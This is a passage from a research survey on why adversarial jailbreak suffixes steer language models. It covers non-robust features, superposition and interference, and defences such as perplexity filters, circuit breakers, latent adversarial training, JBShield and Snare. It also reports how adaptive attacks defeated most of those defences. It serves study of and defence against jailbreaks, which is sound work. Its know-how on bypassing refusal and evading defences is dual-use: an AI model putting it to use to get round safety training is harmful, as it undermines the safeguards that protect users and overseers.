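However, the missing term can't be the whole reason for the gibberish. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added it to GCG and started from random tokens, the output was still nonsense. Starting from a plausible question made GCG's output much more fluent. The search method therefore seems to be part of the cause, as with the perplexity penalty on GCG's jailbreaks. This doesn't explain why the model responds to the nonsense.

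### Meaning or accident

Both readings seem partly right. The transfer of evil twins, the related substitutes for key tokens and the Toronto example are hard to explain unless some tokens contribute their ordinary meaning. The rare tokens and the sensitivity to punctuation fit the idea of accidents better. Plausibly, a few content words set the subject, while the remaining tokens push the model towards one exact wording through effects that have no meaning for a person. This would also explain why twins can transfer well even though strings that force an exact sentence are fragile, since a transferred twin only has to produce a suitable answer.

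The dispute is partly about what counts as meaning. The theory of non-robust features proposes that a pattern could be useful to the model throughout its training data and still mean nothing to people. The model would have learned such a pattern, but the pattern would not be a message in any ordinary sense.

Readable text can also have effects that its meaning doesn't explain. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for readable instructions with no apparent connection to a task. On seven benchmarks, these instructions raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B to 73.2%, compared with 68.0% for a method that optimises relevant instructions. The researchers attribute this gain to idiosyncratic interactions between model, prompt and benchmark. But a single unrelated prompt used for all seven benchmarks did just as well on this model, so the cause may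 be more general, such as a change in how the model sets out its answers.

### From harmless prompts to jailbreaks

A jailbreak suffix follows a readable request that already conveys the subject, so it only has to get the model to comply. An evil twin must convey the subject itself because it replaces the whole prompt. Content words that help a twin may therefore be useless in a suffix, except for fragments of an instruction to begin the response in a particular way.

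Twins optimised on Vicuna produced a faithful answer from Llama-2-7B-Chat 64% of the time, but even Huang and colleagues' best jailbreak suffix from Vicuna almost never worked on Llama-2. This could be because models share the meanings of words such as "stars" but not the accidental features that weaken refusal. The comparison is loose, because many twins began as readable questions and Llama-2 had no reason to refuse them.

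The importance of the last token may not carry over to chat models either. In Pythia, the last token of the string comes directly before the continuation, but in a chat model, template tokens separate the suffix from the response, so no suffix token can form a natural word pair with "Sure". The last suffix token may still matter for other reasons, such as its effect on the template tokens.

Chat training may also change the proportions of the roles. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten only 27% of the strings for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the one chat-trained model they tested, compared with 60% for the version without chat training.

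The same analysis would be informative on working suffixes. A researcher could replace each token in turn, record which substitutes still produce a harmful answer, and check whether those substitutes are related in meaning. If they are not, the next step would be to check whether they attract similar amounts of attention from the template tokens. If they do, this would suggest that the suffix works through its effect on attention rather than through a hidden message.

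## Non-robust features and superposition as possible origins

Knowing where a suffix acts does not explain why training produced a model that about 20 tokens can steer. The two main theories come from research on image classifiers, where pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make a network mistake one object for another. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. One theory traces them to patterns in the training data, and the other to the way networks store information.

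### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A classifier learns whatever helps it to predict the right label, whether or not a person would notice it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples exploit exactly this. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the set of changes an attacker may make to the input $x$. A feature is useful if it meets the first condition below, and robustly useful if it also meets the second:

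$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets only the first. It predicts the label on ordinary data, but the attacker can destroy or reverse the connection.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a network has to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1). Ear shape has an average $y f(x)$ of 0.7, and small pixel changes can lower it by at most 0.2, which leaves 0.5. A fine texture has an average of 0.5, but equally small changes can lower it by 0.9, which leaves −0.4. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve accuracy. An attacker can then turn the texture into evidence for the wrong animal while the ears stay the same.

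To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset of pictures that look mislabelled. For each picture, such as one of a dog, they picked a new label at random, such as "cat". They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier called the picture a cat, then stored it under that label. A person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

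On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It could not have learned anything about real cats from the pixel changes if they had exploited only accidents in the first classifier.

The changes could also have added faint traces of a visible cat. A stricter version of the experiment addresses this by giving every image in a class the same wrong label, so that, for example, every dog is labelled a cat. Anything visible in the pictures then points to the wrong answer, yet the network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

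An explanation of where a vulnerability comes from needs evidence that removing the suspected cause reduces the vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues also tested this, by rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features used by a network that already resisted attacks. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was much more robust than usual.

The theory also explains why adversarial images often work on several networks, since networks trained on similar data should pick up the same patterns. Among five network designs, attacks transferred best to those that learned most from the altered pictures. But Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial images that do not use these patterns. Those images did not transfer, and a network could not learn to classify from them. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to result from quirks of a single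 network.

For jailbreaks, the theory would be that a suffix contains patterns that were correlated with compliance, or with harmless requests, in the training data. Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, so if the theory is right, suffixes should transfer widely between them, but they mostly do not, at least for newer models. The theory could still hold if the patterns come from safety training, for which each developer has its own data, but showing this would require evidence about that data, which developers rarely publish.

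### Harmless answer styles that act as suffixes

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, tried to apply the idea to language models. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 harmless prompts in a fixed style, either as poems or as structured lists of points. They then optimised one suffix per style to make the model produce these answers. The loss covered the whole answer instead of just its opening, and the search used no harmful requests.

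Some suffixes were ordinary tokens, and others were free vectors, which require white-box access. The researchers added each suffix to 500 other harmless prompts to see whether it produced the style, and to the 520 AdvBench requests to see whether it worked as a jailbreak. People judged the style and GPT-4 judged the jailbreaks. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Suffix | Llama-2: right style | Llama-2: jailbreaks | Mistral-7B: right style | Mistral-7B: jailbreaks |
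|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 87.2 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| List, tokens | 86.8 | 67.8 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Poem, free vectors | 94.2 | 3.8 | 92.8 | 89.0 |
| List, free vectors | 98.4 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.1 |

The list suffix made of tokens jailbroke Llama-2 on two thirds of requests, although it was optimised only to make harmless answers look like lists. The poem suffix controlled style just as well but never jailbroke the model. So imposing a style is not enough to overcome refusal, and something about lists must matter.

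One possible explanation is that harmful answers are often step-by-step instructions. Zhao and colleagues suspect this when discussing a suffix that they optimised on harmful answers and found to produce bullet points. Another is that a structured answer to a harmless prompt may open with an agreeable line, much like the target prefix, in which case the search would have indirectly come close to GCG's objective. Optimising a suffix on unstyled answers to the same prompts would separate the effect of the list format from the effect of always answering.

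The two free-vector suffixes also differed in how much they changed Llama-2's final internal state. With the poem suffix, the state was almost the same as for the harmful request alone (correlation 0.95). With the list suffix, it resembled the state for the suffix alone (0.78) more than the state for the request. This fits the finding that suffixes with more influence on the template tokens work on more requests, though a correlation can't show that the influence caused the compliance.

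Zhao and colleagues then ran the experiment in reverse. They optimised suffixes on harmful requests and answers, added them to harmless prompts and read the responses. Some suffixes produced a recognisable style. One made the model write simple BASIC programs, and another made it repeat itself. The bullet-point suffix produced bullet points on 78.4% of harmless prompts and jailbroke Llama-2 on 77.8% of harmful ones. The researchers acknowledge that other suffixes had no style they could recognise. Without a count of each kind, it is unclear whether suffixes with a recognisable style are typical.

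Fine-tuning on the harmless data gave a similar split without any suffix. GPT-4o answered 72.7% of harmful requests after training on the lists, compared with 4.9% after training on the poems and 0.5% after training on a random selection of harmless answers. Llama-2 answered 80.4%, 14.2% and 20.2% respectively. Models therefore seem to associate list-like answers with compliance quite generally.

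These results are good evidence that a suffix can carry a pattern that also matters on harmless prompts, but weak evidence for non-robust features, because people can easily recognise a list. Zhao and colleagues say that they studied features people can identify and that there may be others that produce no recognisable style. Their features are also properties of the model's answers, not of the input as in the work of Ilyas and colleagues. Finding a numbered list in the answer does not explain what about the suffix's tokens makes the model write one.

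### How small overlaps add up

The second theory is based on the idea that a network may need to keep track of far more features than its layers have dimensions. A "feature" here is something the network represents as a direction in its activations, such as "this text is French". Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference because the directions overlap. In two dimensions, for example, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third must overlap with at least one of them.

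Suppose feature 1 has the direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ = (1, 0) and feature 2 has $\mathbf{v}_2$ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. An input activates only feature 2, with strength 1, so the layer contains (0.6, 0.8). To find out how active feature 1 is, a later layer takes the dot product with $\mathbf{v}_1$ and gets 0.6 instead of zero. With many features, the reading for feature $j$ is

$$\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(\mathbf{v}_j^\top \mathbf{v}_i)$$

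where $a_i$ is the true strength of feature $i$ and the sum is the interference. A network can cope with this if few features are active at a time. It can subtract a small amount, say 0.7, and treat anything below zero as zero, which removes the false reading of 0.6.

An attacker can choose combinations that ordinary inputs almost never contain. Suppose 100 features each overlap with feature $j$ by only 0.1. Activating one of them with strength 1 adds 0.1 to the reading, which the network ignores. Activating all 100 with strength 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0, which is well above the cut-off. Both changes have the same overall size, because the square root of 100 × 0.1² is also 1. In general, if $m$ features each overlap by $\epsilon$ and the attacker spreads a change of total size $B$ evenly over them, the reading moves by

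$$m \cdot \epsilon \cdot \frac{B}{\sqrt{m}} = \epsilon B \sqrt{m}$$

so the same budget does more damage the more overlapping features there are. With negative overlaps, the attacker can lower a reading in the same way. If the reading is a refusal signal, a suffix could reduce it through a hundred features that have nothing to do with refusal.

This would explain why suffixes look like gibberish, since the features they activate would have no common subject, and why there are so many of them, since many different combinations would add up to the same total. But the comparison with images is loose. An image attacker can change each pixel only slightly, whereas someone writing a suffix can choose any tokens, so each token could have a large effect and the attack would not need many small overlaps.

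### Evidence from toy models and images

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) first connected this interference to adversarial examples, using networks small enough to calculate the worst attack directly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) repeated and extended the experiment. Its toy network compresses 100 numbers into 20 and tries to reconstruct the originals. If the input numbers are rarely active together, the network learns to store more of them, with overlap between them. Researchers can therefore increase superposition by making the inputs sparser.

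They trained 30 such networks with different levels of sparsity. The more features a network stored per dimension, the more an attack of fixed size disturbed its reconstruction, with a correlation of about 0.99 for the original kind of attack. The one exception was a dip in vulnerability when the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the connection in the other direction, by training the toy networks on attacked inputs. This made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features they stored per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Some of the robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so which features overlap seems to matter as well as how many.

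Researchers can't measure superposition directly in a realistic network, because nobody has a list of its true features. Gorton and Lewis instead assessed it indirectly in ResNet18, an image classifier, using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions of ResNet18 more accurately than those of standard versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and see whether its robustness changed, so the more important half of the causal argument, that superposition affects robustness, rests on the toy networks.

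Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether the overlaps predict the attack itself. Their toy network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it and has to name the class with the most evidence. If $W_e$ is the compression and $\mathbf{w}_j$ and $\mathbf{w}_k$ are the directions for the true class and the wrong one, the most effective small change to the input is

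$$\boldsymbol{\delta} \propto W_e^\top (\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j)$$

The predicted change to each input number is proportional to how far its direction points from the true class towards the wrong one. A standard gradient attack found changes that closely matched these predictions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0.00 for random changes. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attack attempts failed.

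Attacks transferred better between two of these networks when they had arranged their features similarly. Only 5% transferred when the inputs for different classes were unrelated and each network found its own arrangement, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the data forced all networks into nearly the same one. Similar feature arrangements could also explain why optimised strings keep much of their effect within the Qwen family but lose it on other developers' models, though no one has compared how features overlap in those models.

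The predictions held less well for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues compressed a vision transformer's internal representation into a few dimensions just before it chose between the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The overlaps between class directions predicted the attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89 in two dimensions but only 0.16 in ten, where attacks still succeeded. Those attacks may have used interference in earlier layers or something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but is not necessary for them.

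### Shared features in suffixes

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) applied some of these tools to language models in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used pretrained autoencoders to list the features that each adversarial suffix activated most strongly, then compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear on at least one list. Suffixes from different models had an average overlap of 0.36 with each other and 0.09 with random text. If each list had ten features, two suffixes would share about five, and a suffix and a random text would share fewer than two.

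This suggests that the searches find suffixes with similar effects inside the models, which fits the finding that a small network can learn to write working suffixes from examples. However, the comparison does not show that the shared features cause jailbreaks, since they could simply be features for gibberish. Comparing working suffixes with strings that GCG rejected would help, because both are gibberish but the rejected strings don't work.

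Saiyed and colleagues also placed an autoencoder inside each of six models, so that the later layers received its reconstruction instead of the original activations. They ran GCG against the altered models, with gradients passing through the autoencoder. The median success rate fell from 55.0% on the unaltered models to 19.05%. For BEAST, which builds suffixes by beam search without gradients, it fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

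Interference offers a natural explanation, because an autoencoder that keeps only the strongest few features discards many of the small activations the attack would depend on. In one result that fits this explanation, 0.9% of suffixes made for the plain Gemma-2-9B model worked on a version whose autoencoder kept about 11 features per token, compared with 21.2% when it kept about 310.

But the autoencoder's reconstruction is never exact, and suffixes are fragile, so any disturbance of the same size might have broken them. Adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error would be a simple way to check. The autoencoder also made the search harder. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG's final loss averaged 1.08 with the autoencoder and 0.82 without it. In a separate test, suffixes found through the autoencoder worked on the plain model 24% of the time after 500 steps and 64% after 1,500, so the shorter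 searches had stopped too early. Part of the drop in success may therefore be due to slower optimisation rather than to the model having less to exploit.

### Whether networks are as tangled as the theory assumes

Much of the original evidence for superposition came from single neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs. The most famous, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread this evidence. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but they did not mix unrelated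 things either.

Results in language models were similar. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that one can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

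In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a compatible result by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

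*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a blog post by inneratom-ai, disputes that this makes models simple. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Each neuron may have a clear function even as the number used together grows with model size.

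Jailbreaks could exploit overlap between directions even if the neurons are clean. A neuron that only ever adds "John" still adds it along some direction in the residual stream, and that direction can overlap with the one for refusal. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream has much more to store in the space available. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 dimensions. That many directions can't all be at right angles, so some must overlap.

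The neuron findings therefore weaken one argument for superposition, but the interference that the theory depends on remains. They may even make the theory easier to test, since neurons with known functions could provide the list of features that Gorton and Lewis lacked. But work towards a complete list may slow down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into understandable parts, towards work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives practical reasons, such as the need to investigate unwanted behaviour and to catch problems that may not appear in models' written reasoning.

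### Testing the theories on refusals

Neither theory easily explains a result from Meade and colleagues. They trained the base model of Llama-2-7B-Chat to imitate the chat model, and the imitation was as safe as the original on plain requests but far easier for GCG to break. The two models have the same number of dimensions and learned from the same pretraining text, so neither a shortage of space nor patterns in that text can explain the difference by itself. Safety training must have changed how much of the sensitivity an attack can exploit.

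The mislabelled-image experiment on non-robust features has a fairly direct equivalent for language models. Researchers would take a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, assign each at random to "answer" or "refuse", and search for a suffix that makes an existing chat model respond as assigned. They would need to discard suffixes with readable clues, since a search for refusals may simply add the name of a weapon. They would then train a base model on the remaining results and test it on requests without suffixes. If it refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones, the suffixes must have contained patterns that are associated with harm in ordinary text.

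To test the superposition explanation, researchers need to change the overlaps between features without changing the rest of the model. Training language models of different widths would change the overlaps, but wider models are also more capable. Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction in their toy network at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not alter that class's inputs. A comparable experiment would penalise any overlap between the refusal direction and the directions in which a model's neurons write during safety training. If suffixes exploit interference, GCG should then need many more steps, even though the model refuses the same plain requests as before.

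Researchers can run a smaller test on a model that is already trained. If a suffix works through many small overlaps, switching off any one of the features it activates should have little effect, but switching off all of them should make the model refuse again. Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped most attacks by weakening only the strongest contributions to the template tokens. This could reflect a few large effects or many small ones, because a single contribution from an attention head can combine many features. Researchers would have to break those contributions down into features to tell which.

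## Defences as tests of the explanations

Defences offer another way to test the explanations. If an explanation correctly identifies the cause of the vulnerability, removing that cause should stop new attacks optimised against the changed model, as well as known ones. A defence that stops only the suffixes its developers had already collected may just have changed which suffixes work.

This inference can go wrong because a defence may fail even when the explanation behind it is right, if the training was too weak or removed only part of the cause. A defence may also succeed by making working suffixes harder to find without getting rid of them, even if the explanation is wrong. Jain and colleagues point out that this often happened with image classifiers. Filters that cleaned up images stalled the attacker's optimiser and looked effective until someone adjusted the optimiser.

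Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, demonstrated the second problem using a harmless rule, that a model must never write the word "purple". It is clear which outputs break this rule, so every failure is a failure to enforce it. They fine-tuned three small models, which then obeyed the rule on every ordinary test question. With GCG suffixes added, the models obeyed it at most 3.5% of the time.

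Next, they trained the models on ten of these suffixes. The models then resisted every attack with ten new suffixes that GCG had optimised on the earlier versions. But the retrained models obeyed the rule only 0% to 8.7% of the time when GCG optimised suffixes directly on them. On one model, the search needed about 100 steps at first, more than 500 after fine-tuning and 2,300 after training on suffixes. A researcher who stopped the search at 500 steps would have wrongly concluded that the final version of this model was robust.

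### Attacks that look unnatural

The earliest defences were based on the assumption that an attack looks different from ordinary text. Jain and colleagues set a perplexity threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so that none of these requests would trigger the filter. The filter caught at least 99% of GCG prompts on each of five models. It also rejected 6% of ordinary instructions on average, or 9% when it checked the text in short windows. When the researchers had GCG try to lower perplexity as well as the attack loss, it could not do both.

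Paraphrasing relies on a similar assumption, that a rewritten prompt will keep the request and lose the suffix. When ChatGPT rewrote each prompt, GCG's success on Vicuna-7B fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix. However, paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%. Jain and colleagues confirmed that an attacker with access to the rewriting model's weights could defeat this defence.

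A third defence, retokenisation, leaves the characters of a prompt unchanged but randomly splits some tokens into smaller pieces. This lowered GCG's success from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. Some suffixes evidently depend on their exact tokens, but many still worked when the same text was split differently.

Jain and colleagues attributed their defences' success to weak text optimisers and warned that the optimisers might improve. Both AutoDAN attacks appeared the same year and produced readable prompts. In *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 71% to 9%, but the rate for Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN stayed at 49%. The filter detects one search method's output without changing the model, so its success can't show which part of the model a suffix acts on.

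### Interrupting the harmful answer

Other defences assume that harmful content has a recognisable state inside the model, whatever prompt produced it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model so that it can no longer use this state. Let $\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}$ be the original model's internal vector and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$ the vector in the model being trained. On harmful text the first loss applies, and on harmless text the second:

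$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0, \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{old}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \|\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}\|$$

If the old vector for a harmful passage is (3, 4), a new vector of (4, 3) has a loss of 0.96, while (4, −3), which is at right angles to the old one, has a loss of zero. After training, the model usually breaks off or writes nonsense when it begins a harmful answer. Some training examples contain only the harmful answer, because if the request were included, the model would refuse and never enter the state that training is meant to change.

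The table gives attack success rates in per cent. R2D2 is a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had trained against GCG suffixes.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
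| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Free input vectors | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |

R2D2 resisted GCG slightly better than the model with circuit breakers but remained vulnerable to PAIR, so training against GCG had not removed a cause the two attacks share. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate of every attack tested and reduced general benchmark scores by less than 1%. They also raised the share of ordinary user prompts that Llama-3 refused from 2.2% to 6.2%.

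The large effect of circuit breakers on prefilling fits the idea that ordinary safety training mainly protects the opening of an answer, since circuit breakers also protect the rest. But they act on the harmful answer, so a suffix could still make "Sure, here is" likely in the same way as before. Even if circuit breakers stopped every attack, that would be little evidence about how suffixes work.

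Zou, Phan and colleagues also tried detecting the harmful state without changing it. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal vectors and stopped the answer when a classifier flagged any token. On Llama-3, with the threshold set to match the circuit breakers' 6.2% rate of false refusals, GCG succeeded 9.1% of the time against the better classifier and 2.5% against circuit breakers. This supports the view that harmful answers have a recognisable internal state. But the attacks weren't designed to evade the classifiers, so the results don't show whether an attacker could produce a harmful answer without that state.

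### Training against internal attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to respond well anyway. Doing this with GCG is very expensive. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the model's internal vectors instead of the text. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the model into its earlier layers $f$ and later layers $g$. For each harmful request $x$ with a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$, they first find the shift $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer most likely, then train the model to refuse despite it:

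$$\delta^\star = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta), \tilde{y}\big), \qquad \min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x)+\delta^\star), y\big)$$

In practice, the training attacks four layers at once and includes ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. The method assumes that any successful attack resembles some internal shift no larger than $\epsilon$, but it doesn't require knowing which internal direction a suffix uses.

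The next table shows success rates on Llama-3-8B in per cent. The last column combines latent attacks with similar attacks on the input vectors.

| Attack | Original | More refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |

Further refusal training without any attacks, shown in the middle column, accounts for most of the drop in GCG's success. The internal attacks make a clearer difference to PAIR, which became more successful after refusal training alone. On Llama-2, the method matched or beat R2D2's procedure on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to jailbreak their Llama-3 model by hand.

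Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, built a defence on the refusal direction. They first compared harmful requests with successful jailbreaks of the same requests, using GCG, PAIR, Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN and hand-written prompts on three models. All four attacks moved the residual stream away from the refusal direction much more than expected by chance. When they reset the component along that direction to its average value for plain harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working.

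Resetting the signal to a normal value is a more careful test than adding the whole direction. It shows that a low signal is necessary for the attacks to succeed, but not that it is sufficient.

The defence trains a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is removed, so that refusal no longer depends on it. If suffixes work mainly by weakening that direction, they should fail against the trained model. Yu and colleagues report that all three models became significantly more robust to a wide range of attacks. This supports the explanation, but training a model to refuse under any large internal disturbance might also improve robustness. Training a second model with a random direction removed instead would separate the two effects.

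*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) reports that latent adversarial training with noise made refusal more concentrated in Llama-2-7B. This complicates the idea that a robust model must spread refusal over many directions. Removing a refusal direction computed from the model itself disabled refusal more effectively than in models trained by two other methods, while directions computed from other models did less damage. A defence can therefore make a model more robust to one kind of attack but more vulnerable to another.

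### Detecting harm and compliance together

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) assume that a jailbroken model still recognises harm but that a second signal overrides that recognition. They compute a "toxic" direction from the differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and a "jailbreak" direction from the differences between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt that activates both, then adds the toxic direction to the model's internal vectors and subtracts the jailbreak direction.

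With 30 example jailbreaks per attack type, JBShield lowered the average success of nine attacks on five models from 61% to 2%. Either of its two changes alone left success at 12% to 13%, so they are partly interchangeable. One of them strengthens a signal associated with refusal, which could stop many attacks even if the explanation of the jailbreak signal were wrong.

The two directions are also harder to interpret than the account requires. The researchers interpret each direction by listing the vocabulary tokens it matches best. For several readable attacks on Mistral-7B, the jailbreak direction matches words such as "sure" and "yes". For GCG, it matches "CHANT", "Subject" and two word fragments, which do not suggest compliance.

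The toxic direction has a similar problem. The researchers took 850 AutoDAN prompts and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one. JBShield still detected the toxic signal in 692 of them on Mistral-7B and 686 on Vicuna-13B, compared with 23 on Llama-2-7B. On Mistral and Vicuna, the direction seems to respond partly to the role-play text around the request, which weakens the evidence that those models recognise harm inside an AutoDAN jailbreak.

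When JBShield's developers tested it against attacks that took the defence into account, the success rate was at most 18% on any model and usually zero. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that this robustness did not hold under stronger adaptive testing.

### Misleading the optimiser

Snare needs no account of why the vulnerability exists. Du and colleagues chose 100 rare "trap" tokens and fine-tuned models so that an attacker's search would be drawn towards them. If $S$ is a random suffix, $S'$ the same suffix with one token replaced by a trap token, and $\mathcal{L}$ the attack loss, two of the training terms are

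$$\max\big(0,\; \mathcal{L}(S') - \mathcal{L}(S) + \gamma\big), \qquad \max\big(0,\; \eta - \mathcal{L}(S')\big)$$

The first term makes the trap attractive by giving it a loss at least $\gamma$ lower than its neighbour's. The second keeps the loss above a floor $\eta$, so that the target prefix stays unlikely. With invented numbers, a search at a loss of 6.0 might find a trap suffix at 4.5 and accept it, although the attack only works below 1.5. The third term makes the gradient favour trap tokens. The fourth trains the model to give a harmless reply without any refusal phrase, which ends a search that uses a keyword list to detect refusals. On two of the three models tested, every AutoDAN run stopped at such a reply and counted it as a success.

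A successful attack may contain trap tokens, which make it traceable. Snare traced 109 of 124 successful jailbreaks (87.9%), but 91 of the 124 came from a single transfer attack, and Snare traced all of those. Among the other four attacks, it traced 18 of 33, including four of nine for GCG. The rate of successful, untraced attacks fell from 53% to 1%, mostly because more attacks failed. The success rate including traced attacks was only 8.3%.

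The traps may not be the main reason attacks fail. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success fell from 28% to zero, but only 20% of its final suffixes contained a trap token. Success stayed at zero when the attacker knew all the trap tokens and avoided them, even with 4,000 steps. Snare also reduced the success of PAIR from 17% to 6% and of hand-written jailbreaks from 38% to 4%, though neither follows gradients towards particular tokens.

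Something in the training must therefore protect the model more generally. Ordinary refusal training on the same requests doesn't fully explain the protection, because AutoDAN's success on Qwen barely changed with that training, from 61% to 62%, but was zero under Snare. Du and colleagues show that the attack loss stays higher and that the search often changes direction. This could mean either that few working suffixes remain or that they are hard for GCG to find. Their tests against informed attackers used only GCG on one model, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

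### What adaptive attacks leave standing

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and none of the twelve proved robust. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so lenient automated grading can't explain the result.

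Nasr and colleagues considered gradient-based attacks still unreliable and generally recommended other automated searches and human testers. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a group of human attackers succeeded every time. A defence that withstands GCG has therefore passed a fairly weak test. They add that such experiments cannot prove a defence robust, since they can only show that an attack failed to break it.

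Readable jailbreaks disproved the assumption that attacks look unnatural. There is also evidence against the assumption that developers can reliably block a harmful internal state. Circuit breakers, one of the twelve defences, failed, and so did JBShield when it was later re-examined. Such states may still exist. The defences may have failed only because the training examples covered too few of these states, or because a single direction measured them poorly.

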